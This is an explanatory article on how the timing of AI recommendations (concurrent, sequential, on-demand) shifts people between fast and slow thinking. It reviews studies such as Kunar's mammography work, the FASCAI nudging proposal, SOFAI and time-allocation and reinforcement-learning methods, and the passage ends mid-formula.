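# Nudging people toward fast or slow thinking in AI-assisted decisions

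## What does it mean for an AI system to nudge someone toward fast or slow thinking?

In AI-assisted decision-making, software recommends and a person decides. Doctors work this way when a program marks suspicious areas on a scan, and so do loan officers when a model scores an application. Designers of such systems have to choose whether the recommendation appears with the problem, after the person has given their own answer, or only if the person asks. The timing can change how much thought the person gives the decision. Researchers in psychology, computing and behavioural economics have asked whether designers could use that effect deliberately to encourage quick responses to some recommendations and careful deliberation about others.

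In breast-cancer screening, for example, detection software draws a box around a suspicious area on a mammogram, and a reader decides whether a cancer is there. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, varied only when the box appeared. In one experiment, readers who saw it immediately missed 26% of cancers and had a false-alarm rate of 30%. When the same readers had to answer first and could then ask for the box, they missed 32% of cancers, but their false-alarm rate was 17%. They asked for the box on only 34% of the images. In a second experiment, the box always appeared after the first answer. Readers then missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the box appeared immediately, and false alarms did not differ significantly.

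The readers were students briefly trained in what a cancerous mass looks like, so the figures don't indicate radiologists' error rates. Comparing the two experiments is also risky, because Kunar urged readers in the second one to take their time after many in the first had answered implausibly fast. Within each experiment, though, the same software led people to make different mistakes depending on when they saw its output. The FDA regulates medical devices in the US, and its guidance for companies that test detection software, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), lists "concurrent or second read" among the factors that may affect clinicians' performance. Researchers call advice concurrent when it appears with the problem, sequential when it follows the person's own first answer, and on-demand when the person has to request it.

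### Fast thinking, slow thinking and metacognition

Dual-process theory, the view that people think in two broad ways, gives the reason to expect such effects. System 1 thinking is fast, automatic and nearly effortless, like recognising a friend's face. System 2 thinking is slow, deliberate and effortful, like working through a long sum. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised these names. They refer to kinds of processing rather than parts of the brain, and psychologists still argue over how distinct the two kinds are.

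System 1 thinking, which includes the pattern-matching of experienced professionals, handles most everyday decisions well. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) accept this in *To Trust or to Think*, but they suspect that users follow AI advice based on a general impression of the system's competence, because weighing every recommendation and its explanation takes more effort than most people will spend. This rule of thumb works when the AI is right but fails when it is wrong, which is when a human check was supposed to help.

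Metacognition is monitoring and steering one's own thinking. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023), which takes the concept from the psychologist John Flavell, gives the example of a device that offers to set a reminder. To answer, its owner has to estimate whether they would remember the task unaided and how busy the coming days will be. People offered on-demand advice have to make a similar estimate of how sure they are and whether a second opinion would help. The readers in Kunar's study were not very selective about this, asking for the prompt on 40% of the images that contained a cancer and 35% of those that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

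### Nudges

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts behaviour without removing any option. For example, a cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts fruit within easy reach and fries further away but still offers both. In *People Prefer System 2 Nudges (Kind Of)* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguished nudges that work through automatic processing (System 1) from those that work through deliberation (System 2). Graphic health warnings and default rules are System 1 nudges because they take effect whether or not people reflect on them. Statistical information and factual disclosures are System 2 nudges because they work only if people think about them.

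Deliberative nudges can seem more respectful, and most people in Sunstein's nationally representative US survey preferred System 2 nudges in important contexts. But many switched when asked to assume that the System 1 nudge was significantly more effective. *Human Agency and Behavioral Economics* (Sunstein, 2017) contrasts "educative" nudges, such as calorie labels, with noneducative ones, such as automatic enrolment in a savings plan. It also gives the best argument for noneducative nudges, which is that people have little time and attention, and a good default lets them devote both to their most pressing concerns.

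Ganapini and colleagues apply the distinction between fast (System 1) and slow (System 2) thinking to AI advice. They call an immediate recommendation a System 1 nudge, and one shown only after the person has made a provisional decision a System 2 nudge. In a metacognitive nudge, the person also answers first, but the system then asks whether they want to see the recommendation and tells them how confident it is and how well it has done before. These nudges are part of FASCAI (Fast and Slow Collaborative AI), a proposal in which a controller chooses among them. The labels describe the kind of thinking a designer hopes to prompt, which may differ from how the user actually thinks.

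In *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Franklin (2022) suggests that an explanation of a single recommendation resembles a disclosure nudge, since it gives someone a little relevant information at the moment of choice. He distinguishes nudges from boosts, which aim to leave people with a lasting skill. An explanation of which factors matter across all cases might be a boost, as might one that shows how a different input would have changed the output. To test whether an explanation is a boost, he proposes taking the AI away later and seeing how people perform without it.

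Many of the designs that slow people down are called cognitive forcing functions. These are steps built into a decision, such as a delay or a compulsory first answer, that interrupt automatic acceptance of the AI's advice. The idea came to AI research from medicine and other high-stakes work. Clinicians had tried checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative because, as Buçinca and colleagues report, diagnostic errors often stem from bias and faulty synthesis of information rather than missing knowledge. Forcing functions only partly overlap with nudges. A compulsory first answer, for example, leaves the final decision to the person but dictates how they reach it. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) point out in *Thinking Twice* that "forcing" implies a lack of choice. In their own experiment, they let participants skip the unaided first answer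 so that the step would still count as a nudge.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Two well-known tendencies explain why an immediate recommendation should strongly influence a person's decision. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, whatever its source. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence, as when a radiologist accepts a flag on an area that looks normal. Designers usually treat both as faults to correct. Ganapini and colleagues instead rely on them in their System 1 nudge, which is supposed to work because these biases make it hard to depart from the machine's recommendation.

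In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) measured anchoring in 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and judged whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight saw it only after making provisional diagnoses. The software showed a confidence score for every finding and added a red flag when the score reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 71% of flagged findings as present, compared with 65% in the other group.

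Because the flag appeared at a fixed threshold, its effect could be measured more precisely. Findings with scores of 59% and 61% are nearly the same, but only the second carries a flag, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at that point is due more to the flag than to the animal's condition. Among radiologists who saw the output at once, the share of findings marked as present rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25% to 40%. A statistical fit across all scores put the jumps at 24 and 11 percentage points, so holding the advice back roughly halved the flag's effect. This reduction was concentrated in findings that did not threaten the animal's life. On critical findings, the two groups accepted flags almost equally often (67% and 65%). That last contrast needs some caution because there were so few participants and Fogliato and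 colleagues looked for it only after seeing the main results.

People can also anchor on their own first answer. The radiologists who diagnosed first later changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, about 5% of those where they and the AI had disagreed. Kunar's readers missed 11% of correctly marked cancers when they saw the box after giving their own answer and 6% when they saw it before, perhaps because some were defending the answer they had already given. A designer who withholds advice at first to keep people from anchoring on it may lead them to anchor on their own answer instead.

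### What sets off deliberation

For a long time, dual-process theories did not adequately explain what makes someone stop and think. If System 2 thinking monitors intuitions and intervenes when needed, it has to be running before anything has triggered it. *What makes us think?* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2015) proposed a three-stage model to solve this problem. Its Type 1 and Type 2 processes correspond to System 1 and System 2 here.

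Their standard example concerns a study of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. Paul, a participant picked at random, is 34, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb, is well spoken and invests a lot of time in his career. The question is whether he is more likely to be a nurse or a doctor. The description suggests a doctor, but based on the group sizes alone, the odds are 199 to 1 that he is a nurse. The description would have to fit doctors more than 199 times as often as nurses for "doctor" to be the better answer.

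At the first stage, the problem prompts several intuitive answers in parallel. "Doctor" comes to mind fastest, but people also notice proportions this extreme quickly, so "nurse" may come to mind without any calculation. The second stage is detecting conflict between these answers. If there is no conflict, or the person misses it, they accept the fastest answer with only a cursory check. If they notice a conflict, they begin a third stage of more effortful thinking, which can take two forms. In rationalisation, the person looks for reasons to keep the first answer and never seriously considers the rival. In decoupling, the person suppresses the first answer and moves to the rival, another intuition, or a new answer that combines several.

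The evidence comes mostly from response times. People take longer over problems like Paul's than over versions in which the description and numbers agree, even when they answer "doctor". They seem to have noticed the conflict and spent the extra time justifying the answer they already had. Pennycook and colleagues tested the model in four experiments, using a rapid version of the task with a single trait in place of the long description. They concluded that detecting a conflict and overriding an intuition are separable steps, and that detection sometimes fails. A biased answer can therefore come from someone who never noticed the conflict or from someone who noticed it and argued it away.

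This is the reasoning behind sequential advice. When the AI's answer appears with the problem, it may become the person's first and easiest answer, with no competing answer to conflict with it. If the person has already committed to an answer, a different one from the AI creates a visible disagreement. Hussein Keke and colleagues describe AI assistance as an external source of conflict. This extends the original model, which concerned competing intuitions prompted by the same problem, and Ganapini and colleagues themselves call the link to slow thinking a conjecture.

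The model also implies that a person who makes the same mistake as the AI will have no disagreement to prompt a second look. When the two do disagree, the person may use the extra thinking to defend their first answer. The radiologists' few revisions would fit that pattern, but they would fit well-founded confidence equally well. A second look can also be brief. Kunar's readers took about 1.25 seconds to give their first answer and half a second to answer again after the prompt, though many of those images involved no disagreement to resolve.

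### Overreliance and underreliance

Researchers need to measure two opposite errors to tell whether a design helps. Overreliance is the share of wrong AI advice that people follow, and underreliance is the share of correct AI advice that they reject.

Suppose two users answer a yes-or-no question for 100 cases, and an AI recommends the right answer in 80 of them. User A sees each recommendation immediately. User B has to complete a step that slows the decision down.

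| | User A | User B, slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct final answers | 76 + 8 = 84 | 70 + 14 = 84 |
| Overreliance | 12/20 = 60% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Underreliance | 4/80 = 5% | 10/80 = 12.5% |

User B caught six more of the AI's errors but rejected six more of its correct answers, so slowing down halved overreliance without changing the score. An evaluator who measured only overreliance would call the design a success, while one who measured only accuracy would find no effect.

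The trade-off between overreliance and underreliance depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *o* overreliance and *u* underreliance, the person's accuracy on a yes-or-no task is *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*). When the AI is right 80% of the time, each extra point of underreliance offsets a four-point reduction in overreliance, which is why the 7.5-point increase cancelled out the 30-point reduction. With the same habits, the slower user would score 7.5 points higher than the faster user if the AI were right 60% of the time, and about 5.6 points lower if it were right 95% of the time.

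Fogliato and colleagues' data show a weak form of the same trade-off. On the findings where they expected experts to disagree least, radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately were correct 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for those who answered first. Because each finding is either present or absent, these figures imply overreliance of 38% versus 34% and underreliance of 4% versus 6%. In a group of 19, these differences could be noise.

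The usual measure of overreliance is also slightly loose. Buçinca and colleagues count every agreement with a wrong AI recommendation, including agreement by people who would have made the same mistake unaided. Researchers can separate these people from those the AI misled by using a sequential design, which records what each person thought before the advice arrived. With a concurrent design, they can do so only if other people attempt the same cases without the AI.

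## How would an AI system choose which kind of thinking to encourage?

In FASCAI, software called the nudging controller decides whether the AI, the person, or both will handle each new problem. If both will, it also decides when the person sees the AI's recommendation. The AI supplies a candidate answer and a confidence level. Ganapini and colleagues leave open how the AI produces its answer, so the controller could in principle work with any kind of model.

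### Five ways to share a decision

The controller can choose among five arrangements. Three are the nudges described earlier. In the other two, the AI or the person decides alone. Ganapini and colleagues illustrate all five with an online grocery order:

- **AI decides.** The AI buys the apples itself.
- **System 1 nudge.** The AI puts apples in the shopper's cart, which suggests buying them.
- **System 2 nudge.** The shopper puts Gala apples in the cart, and the AI then proposes Fuji apples, so the shopper has two products to compare.
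- **Metacognitive nudge.** The shopper puts Gala apples in the cart, and the AI asks whether they would like to see alternatives.
- **Person decides.** The shopper orders without any involvement from the AI.

The list runs from least to most human autonomy and mental effort. A metacognitive nudge ranks above a System 2 nudge because the person has to assess their own knowledge as well as the problem. But the ranking is doubtful for people who decline the offer to see alternatives, because they are finished, while a shopper who receives a System 2 nudge still has to compare two kinds of apple.

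The three nudges follow these steps:

| Step | System 1 nudge | System 2 nudge | Metacognitive nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI shows its recommendation | Person makes a provisional decision | Person makes a provisional decision |
| 2 | Person makes the final decision | AI shows its recommendation | AI offers its recommendation and discloses its confidence and track record |
| 3 | | Person may change their decision | Person chooses whether to look and, if so, may change their decision |
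| 4 | | Person makes the final decision | Person makes the final decision |

Ganapini and colleagues describe the System 1 nudge as giving the person no time to think independently, but its steps include no time limit. In practice, the nudge is ordinary concurrent advice, because someone who wants to work through the problem can still do so with the recommendation on the screen.

The AI also has some freedom in what it recommends. It recommends the best option when there is a clear one, but when two are about equally good, it can pick the one that confirms the person's choice or the one that makes them consider an alternative. The content of the advice then becomes part of the nudge. For example, the AI might recommend Fuji apples even though it rates Gala apples just as highly.

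### Two inputs and six cells

The controller compares how well the person and the AI have done on similar problems in the past, and it checks how confident the AI is in its current recommendation. Ganapini and colleagues chose these inputs because they want complementarity, meaning joint decisions that are better than either party would make alone. For the sake of example, they divide confidence into three levels, which gives six possible situations:

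| AI's confidence | AI has the better record | Person has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Low | System 2 nudge | Person decides alone |
| Medium | System 1 nudge | Metacognitive nudge |
| High | AI decides alone | System 2 nudge |

They don't specify where the confidence levels begin and end, how many past cases a record needs, or what happens when the records are equal. To apply the table to cases, we can assume low confidence means below 60% and high confidence means 90% or more.

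A new loan officer has been right about 70% of similar applications, and the AI about 82%. The AI is 75% confident that the current applicant will repay. Its confidence is medium and its record is better, so the officer receives a System 1 nudge and sees the recommendation immediately.

An experienced dermatologist has correctly diagnosed 90% of similar skin lesions, and the AI 84%. The AI is again 75% confident, but this time the person has the better record. After the dermatologist makes a diagnosis, the system offers to show the AI's opinion, along with its confidence (75%) and past accuracy (84%).

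An insurance claims handler has been right about 78% of similar claims, and the AI about 88%. The AI is 96% confident that a new claim is valid, so it pays the claim without consulting the handler, who can still see the decision.

### How values are meant to change the table

The table is only one version of FASCAI. Decision quality determined the two inputs, but the arrangement in each cell depends on other values, which here are human agency (people controlling their own decisions) and upskilling (people getting better at the task). Ganapini and colleagues therefore prefer System 2 and metacognitive nudges, and want to use System 1 nudges "only when really needed". In four of the six cells, the person forms their own answer first.

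Designers with different priorities would fill in the table differently. Ganapini and colleagues mention speed, safety, privacy and resource use, and note that speed may take priority over other values when time is short. They don't provide a table for that situation, but a designer might replace the System 2 nudges with System 1 nudges, which skip the provisional decision. A designer who put safety first might instead stop the AI from deciding alone, which Ganapini and colleagues say designers could do in high-risk settings. They also suggest a feedback loop for revising the table if decisions get worse or other values suffer.

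However, the proposal has no procedure for turning a set of priorities into a table. It gives no weights for the values and no way to calculate how much accuracy a gain in agency is worth. Values can also conflict within a single cell. People whose records are worse than the AI's have the most to learn, but when the AI's confidence is medium or high, the table gives them a ready-made answer or no decision to make. Ganapini and colleagues expect them to learn by watching the AI, but have not yet tested this.

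### The text and the table disagree

Ganapini and colleagues contradict themselves about what should happen in a case like the claims handler's. They first write that FASCAI will use a System 1 nudge when the AI is highly confident and has the better record. In their table, the AI decides alone in that situation and uses the System 1 nudge at medium confidence. Later they write, in line with the table, that the AI takes the final decision "without consulting the human". In a September 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Ganapini described letting the AI decide alone in this situation as "possible", which is softer than the table but doesn't resolve the contradiction. The paper also includes no explanation of why medium confidence should call for a System 1 nudge.

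In one version, the handler gets a System 1 nudge and could refuse to pay the claim, but in the other, the AI decides alone and the handler could only see the result. The text and the table also differ on when FASCAI limits autonomy. In the text, it does so only where the person has done significantly worse than the AI, while the table requires only that the AI's record be better. Under the table's rule, a handler with a record of 87% would lose the decision to an AI with 88%.

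The two versions would be consistent if the System 1 nudge were the fallback wherever a designer has ruled out decisions by the AI alone. Ganapini and colleagues don't propose this, but they allow designers to use only some of the five arrangements.

The two users from the earlier overreliance example help show which version would produce more accurate decisions. User A, who saw advice immediately, had underreliance of 5% and overreliance of 60%. The slower User B had 12.5% and 30%. If they keep those habits at every confidence level, and the AI is right exactly as often as its confidence implies, the share of correct decisions on yes-or-no questions is:

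| AI's confidence | AI alone | User A, immediate advice | User B, slowed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67.5% | 78.8% |
| 75% | 75% | 81.3% | 83.1% |
| 96% | 96% | 92.8% | 86.8% |

On accuracy alone, the table's choice to slow people down at low confidence is right, and so is its choice to let the AI decide at high confidence, where these users would overrule more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Its choice at medium confidence is harder to defend, because immediate advice gives the best results only when the AI's confidence is between 80% and about 89%. Below that range it is better to slow the person down, as in the loan officer's case at 75%, and above it the AI does better alone. The exact limits mean little, since real people's habits would probably change with the difficulty of the case, but the range in which a System 1 nudge is the most accurate choice could be narrow.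 The version in the text gives up some accuracy at high confidence to give the person a veto, which fits better with agency as a stated value.

### Averages, confidence and anchoring

The comparison of track records can favour the wrong party on a particular case. Suppose a loan officer and an AI have each judged the same 100 applications:

| | AI correct | Officer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80 salaried applicants | 73 | 62 |
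| 20 self-employed applicants | 12 | 18 |
| All 100 | 85 | 80 |

The AI has the better overall record, so a controller using that record would give the officer a System 1 nudge on a self-employed applicant whenever the AI's confidence was medium. This would encourage the officer to defer to the AI on applications that the officer judges more accurately than the AI does. Giving each group to whoever judges it better would produce 91 correct decisions. FASCAI compares records on "similar problems", so it could keep separate records for the two groups, but someone would first have to know that employment status mattered and then collect enough cases of each kind.

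Having the person answer first doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) examines an experiment in which people judged defendants' risk of re-arrest. The paper suggests that answering first can improve how people rely on an AI without helping them recognise when the AI is likely to do better than they would.

Using the table would also make the records less informative. When the AI has the better record and its confidence is medium or high, the person never gives an unaided answer, so the controller gets no new data on how well they do alone. A loan officer who improved from 70% to 85% could keep receiving System 1 nudges because of an old record. New unaided answers would come only from cases where the AI's confidence was low. Those cases are likely to be harder than average, so they would understate the officer's progress.

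The scheme also needs the AI's confidence to be calibrated. A calibrated AI is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. If an overconfident AI is right in only 75% of those cases but has a better record than the person, the controller will let it decide them alone, and it will get one in four wrong. Overconfidence does the most damage here because nobody checks the AI's decisions. When the person has the better record, the same overconfidence leads to a System 2 nudge, so the person at least forms their own view.

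The metacognitive nudge depends on the person's calibration too. Ganapini and colleagues reserve it for experts who can reliably assess their own abilities, but the only criterion in the table is a better record than the AI's. Someone who is right 62% of the time would qualify if the AI was right 58% of the time, even if they judged their own abilities poorly. *Beyond Awareness* (2025) treats calibrated self-confidence as something designers have to look for, and tests ways of identifying the users who have it.

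FASCAI's most unusual feature is its deliberate use of anchoring, a bias that other designers usually try to reduce. Anchoring draws people toward wrong recommendations as well as correct ones, and at 75% confidence a quarter of the recommendations will be wrong. Exploiting a bias also raises an ethical objection, even when the aim is to help the person.

FASCAI varies only the timing of advice, but what comes with the advice also matters. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which people estimated sale prices, first alone and then with an AI. Those who received no explanation stayed closer to their own first estimates, while those who received a standard explanation of how much each input had contributed tended to stay closer to the AI's. The same System 2 nudge could therefore anchor people more strongly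 to either their own estimate or the AI's, depending on the explanation. The FASCAI table also has no cell for designs that show an explanation without a recommendation, which *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) models alongside immediate and delayed recommendations.

### Seven research questions

Ganapini and colleagues presented FASCAI as a proposal and listed seven questions for research:

1. Do AI nudges produce a significant anchoring effect?
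2. Is that effect comparable to the one that human nudges produce?
3. Do people accept AI nudges as a way of working with a machine?
4. Do they accept System 1 nudges from an AI more or less readily than System 2 nudges?
5. Are FASCAI's decisions better than those of people alone or AI alone?
6. Do people learn more over time with FASCAI than by making decisions by themselves?
7. Does FASCAI preserve human agency?

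The second question matters because a positive answer would let designers draw on the large literature about human nudges. Ganapini and colleagues sketch tests for the last three questions, but the tests have gaps. They would compare FASCAI with the person alone and the AI alone. This could show that the combination helps, but not that the controller does, because a system that always gave a System 2 nudge might do equally well. To measure learning, they would test people before and after they use FASCAI. Any improvement might come from practice alone, so answering the sixth question also requires a second group that practises without the AI. To measure agency, they would look for decisions that depart from the nudge, but this would miss people who exercise agency by thinking hard and then agreeing with the AI.

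No published test of FASCAI appears to exist as of late 2026, but other experiments are relevant to parts of it. On anchoring, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts moved about halfway from their own estimates towards an AI's advice (a mean weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it). The effect appeared stronger under time stress. This suggests that the answer to the first question is yes, although moving halfway towards a second opinion can also be a sensible way to combine two imperfect estimates.

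Hussein Keke and colleagues came close to testing the System 2 nudge, since most of their participants either answered brain teasers before getting help from ChatGPT or had its help available from the start. However, ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so following them could never be a mistake. In addition, participants who had help from the start saw an answer only if they clicked on a prompt, so that condition is a poor stand-in for a System 1 nudge.

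*Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (2026) describes software that classifies users as intuitive or analytical and chooses messages about household energy to suit their apparent style of thinking. FASCAI's controller instead uses track records and the AI's confidence. In a trial with 15 people, the energy software classified 11 as intuitive and 4 as analytical, and participants rated its nudges 4.73 out of 5 on average. *AI Nudging and Decision Quality* reports an experiment with 837 US college students, but it uses "AI nudging" to mean shopping badges such as Amazon's Choice.

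### SOFAI, the version without people

The FASCAI team's published experiments test a different architecture, SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), which chooses between two kinds of problem-solving inside a machine. SOFAI's fast solvers rely on past experience, and its slow solvers reason through the problem. Every problem goes to a fast solver first, and a metacognitive agent then decides whether to accept the answer or call a slow solver. In an invited talk, *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Rossi (2024) promised experimental results for SOFAI but said only that the theory could help design the human-machine version.

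Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, give the algorithm for a system that finds its way across a grid with hidden penalties. The agent sets its trust in the fast solver to the lower of two figures, the solver's confidence in the current move and the share of its past moves that broke no constraint. If trust exceeds a risk-aversion setting and the run is going about as well as usual, the agent accepts the fast move. Otherwise it checks whether there is time for the slow solver. If there is, then apart from occasional random choices, it calls the slow solver when

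expected gain in reward ≥ (expected time ÷ time remaining) − *r*

The system learns the adjustment term *r* by solving old problems again with only the slow solver. If the slow solver would have done better, *r* changes to favour calling it in future.

SOFAI sets its trust in a solver at the lower of the solver's confidence and its past record, which protects it from a confident solver with a bad record. FASCAI lacks this safeguard. If an AI had 95% confidence and a record of 55%, and the person's record was 50%, FASCAI's table would have the AI decide alone, whereas SOFAI's rule would set trust at 55%. SOFAI also represents one value, caution, as a number that designers can adjust. Raising risk aversion from its lowest to its highest setting reduced average violations per route from 1.75 to 0.94 and increased use of the slow solver from 22% to 34%.

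*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) presented SOFAI to a wider audience in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. On the grid, SOFAI took 100 milliseconds per route on average, compared with 236 for the slow solver alone, and earned a better average reward (−156 against −208). However, its routes were longer than the slow solver's (16.3 moves against 11.5) and it took more time than the fast solver, although Fabiano and colleagues describe it as better than either solver on every criterion. In a second test, they paired a language model with a conventional planning program. The pair solved every problem, as the planning program did alone, and found the shortest plan 76% of the time, compared with 46% for the program alone. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) extends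 the approach so that the fast and slow solvers work on a problem together over several rounds.

These results provide little evidence about whether FASCAI would work. Bonnefon and Rahwan, in *Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow*, point out that machines don't think fast and slow in the way dual-process models describe people doing. *Thinking Fast And Slow In Human-Centered AI* criticises AI research for using the idea as a "token reference", for instance by treating "fast" as another word for "neural". SOFAI's division between data-driven and rule-based solvers comes close to that, although its authors say they aren't trying to copy the brain.

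When SOFAI calls its slow solver, the solver runs, but a person who receives a System 2 nudge may glance at the recommendation and move on. SOFAI can also solve an old problem again to find out whether slow reasoning would have helped. FASCAI's controller can't get a person to judge a case afresh after they have seen the AI's answer, so it would have to use data from other people or other cases to estimate the benefit of slowing someone down.

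## Can the right moment to slow someone down be calculated or learned?

FASCAI's designers filled in their table by hand. Other researchers have tried to derive the timing from a mathematical model of how people weigh advice, or to learn it from records of past decisions. Slowing someone down helps most when the AI is wrong and the person would reach the right answer with more thought. A system can't observe either condition when a case arrives, so every method has to estimate or assume them.

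### A formula for anchoring

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief given new evidence. For example, someone might have to predict whether a student will pass or fail a class. The prior ratio is how likely passing seemed relative to failing before the person looked at this student. The evidence ratio is how well the student's details fit someone who passes relative to someone who fails. The AI ratio is the same comparison for the AI's prediction. A rational person multiplies the three ratios and predicts a pass if the product is above 1.

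To represent biased people, Rastogi and colleagues raise each ratio to a power:

odds of a pass = (evidence ratio)ᵅ × (AI ratio)ᵝ × (prior ratio)ᵞ

For an unbiased person, all three exponents equal 1. β is above 1 when a person anchors on the AI, and γ is above 1 when they show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what they already believed. β is negative when a weak argument for an answer pushes people towards the opposite one, which is called the weak evidence effect.

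Suppose the person has no prior leaning, so the prior ratio is 1. The student's record suggests a fail, with an evidence ratio of 0.4. The AI predicts a pass with a ratio of 2, which corresponds to being right two times in three. At β = 1, the product is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the person predicts a fail. At β = 2, it is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the person predicts a pass. The prediction changes when β rises above about 1.3.

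Rastogi and colleagues didn't estimate the exponents from data. They measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI, which also rises when people overestimate its accuracy. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, although it was right on only 66.5% of the test data. Someone who believed this would use an AI ratio of about 5.7 instead of 2, and would predict a pass in the example even with β at 1. Extra time might help a person adjust away from an anchor, but it wouldn't correct a false belief about the AI's accuracy.

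The formula also treats the student's details and the AI's prediction as separate pieces of evidence. If the AI based its prediction on the same details, the prediction adds less information than its accuracy suggests, and the formula gives it too much weight even when β = 1.

### Dividing limited time

One explanation of anchoring is that people start at the anchor and adjust gradually, stopping at the first plausible answer because adjusting takes effort. If so, more time should let them adjust further. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After 15 practice cases, participants predicted the results of 36 students while seeing the AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on early.

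In eight of the cases, the experimenters had reversed a correct AI prediction to give participants good reason to disagree. Disagreement on these cases rose from 48% at 10 seconds to 67% at 25 seconds. The fitted increase was about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points. On the other 28 cases, people disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had.

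Organisations can't give every case 25 seconds, or the equivalent in a real job, so Rastogi and colleagues ask how to divide a total time *T* among *N* cases to maximise average accuracy. Accuracy on each case follows the formula for overreliance and underreliance given earlier, except that both rates now depend on the time allowed. Because nobody knows in advance whether the AI is right, they sort cases into two groups, by whether the AI's confidence is high or low, and give every case in a group the same time.

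Their solution rests on an assumption with two halves. When the AI's confidence is low, more time never makes the final decision less accurate. When its confidence is high, more time never makes it more accurate. It follows that moving time from high-confidence to low-confidence cases can't reduce accuracy. The best policy therefore gives high-confidence cases the minimum allowed time, *t*min, and low-confidence cases everything that remains, *t*max:

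*t*max × (share of low-confidence cases) + *t*min × (share of high-confidence cases) = *T* ÷ *N*

If half the cases are low-confidence and the average budget is 17.5 seconds per case, giving each high-confidence case the minimum of 10 seconds leaves 25 seconds for each low-confidence case.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The second half of the assumption is more doubtful, since an AI can be confident and wrong, and extra time might then help the person notice. Rastogi and colleagues recommend a minimum time above zero in case the AI's confidence is poorly calibrated.

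To test the policy, experimenters had 479 people each judge 40 students. They trained the AI on seven facts about each student but showed participants ten, so that participants had something to contribute. The AI alone was right 60% of the time.

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and its confidence low |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
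| Constant time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time by confidence | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time by confidence, with confidence shown | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy was about the same under every policy, and no group with the AI beat the people who worked without it, although those people had 25 seconds for every case. Giving people more or less time depending on the AI's confidence made no measurable difference by itself. Telling participants whether the AI's confidence was low or high helped them reject its low-confidence errors, but they did 18 points worse on those cases than people who never saw the AI's answer. Because no group saw the confidence label without the time policy, the label may explain the whole improvement.

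The policy also failed on high-confidence cases, where people with only 10 seconds should have agreed with the AI more often. They agreed 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the constant-time and random-time groups. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that participants grew to distrust the AI because they had plenty of time only on the cases it handled badly. The AI was also overconfident. It was right on only 70% of the high-confidence cases, which were those with a confidence of at least 75%.

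### Learning a policy from recorded decisions

Buçinca and Gajos, who worked on the 2021 study of forcing functions, later developed a method with new colleagues that needs no formula for how people think. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of assistance as a Markov decision process, in which a system repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. What happens next depends only on the current state and action.

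Participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. Someone who wanted to become more flexible, for instance, would do better with pilates than with running. The state had five parts:

- the participant's need for cognition (how much a person seeks and enjoys effortful thinking), high or low, from four questionnaire items
- which of four concepts decided the question: intensity, goal, medical condition or safety
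- whether the AI's recommendation was right
- whether the participant had got more than 60% of earlier questions on that concept right
- whether the participant had done well or badly on three opening questions

This gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible states. In each, the system could offer no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation and explanation on demand.

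The reward was *r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*, where *p* is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly and *d* is 1 if they later answer a question on the same concept correctly without the AI. Setting λ to 0 produces a policy optimized for accuracy, and setting it to 1 produces one optimized for learning.

The algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a score *Q* for every combination of state and assistance, and adjusts it after each recorded decision:

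new *Q* = old *Q* + *k* × (*r* + *g* × best *Q* in the next state − old *Q*)

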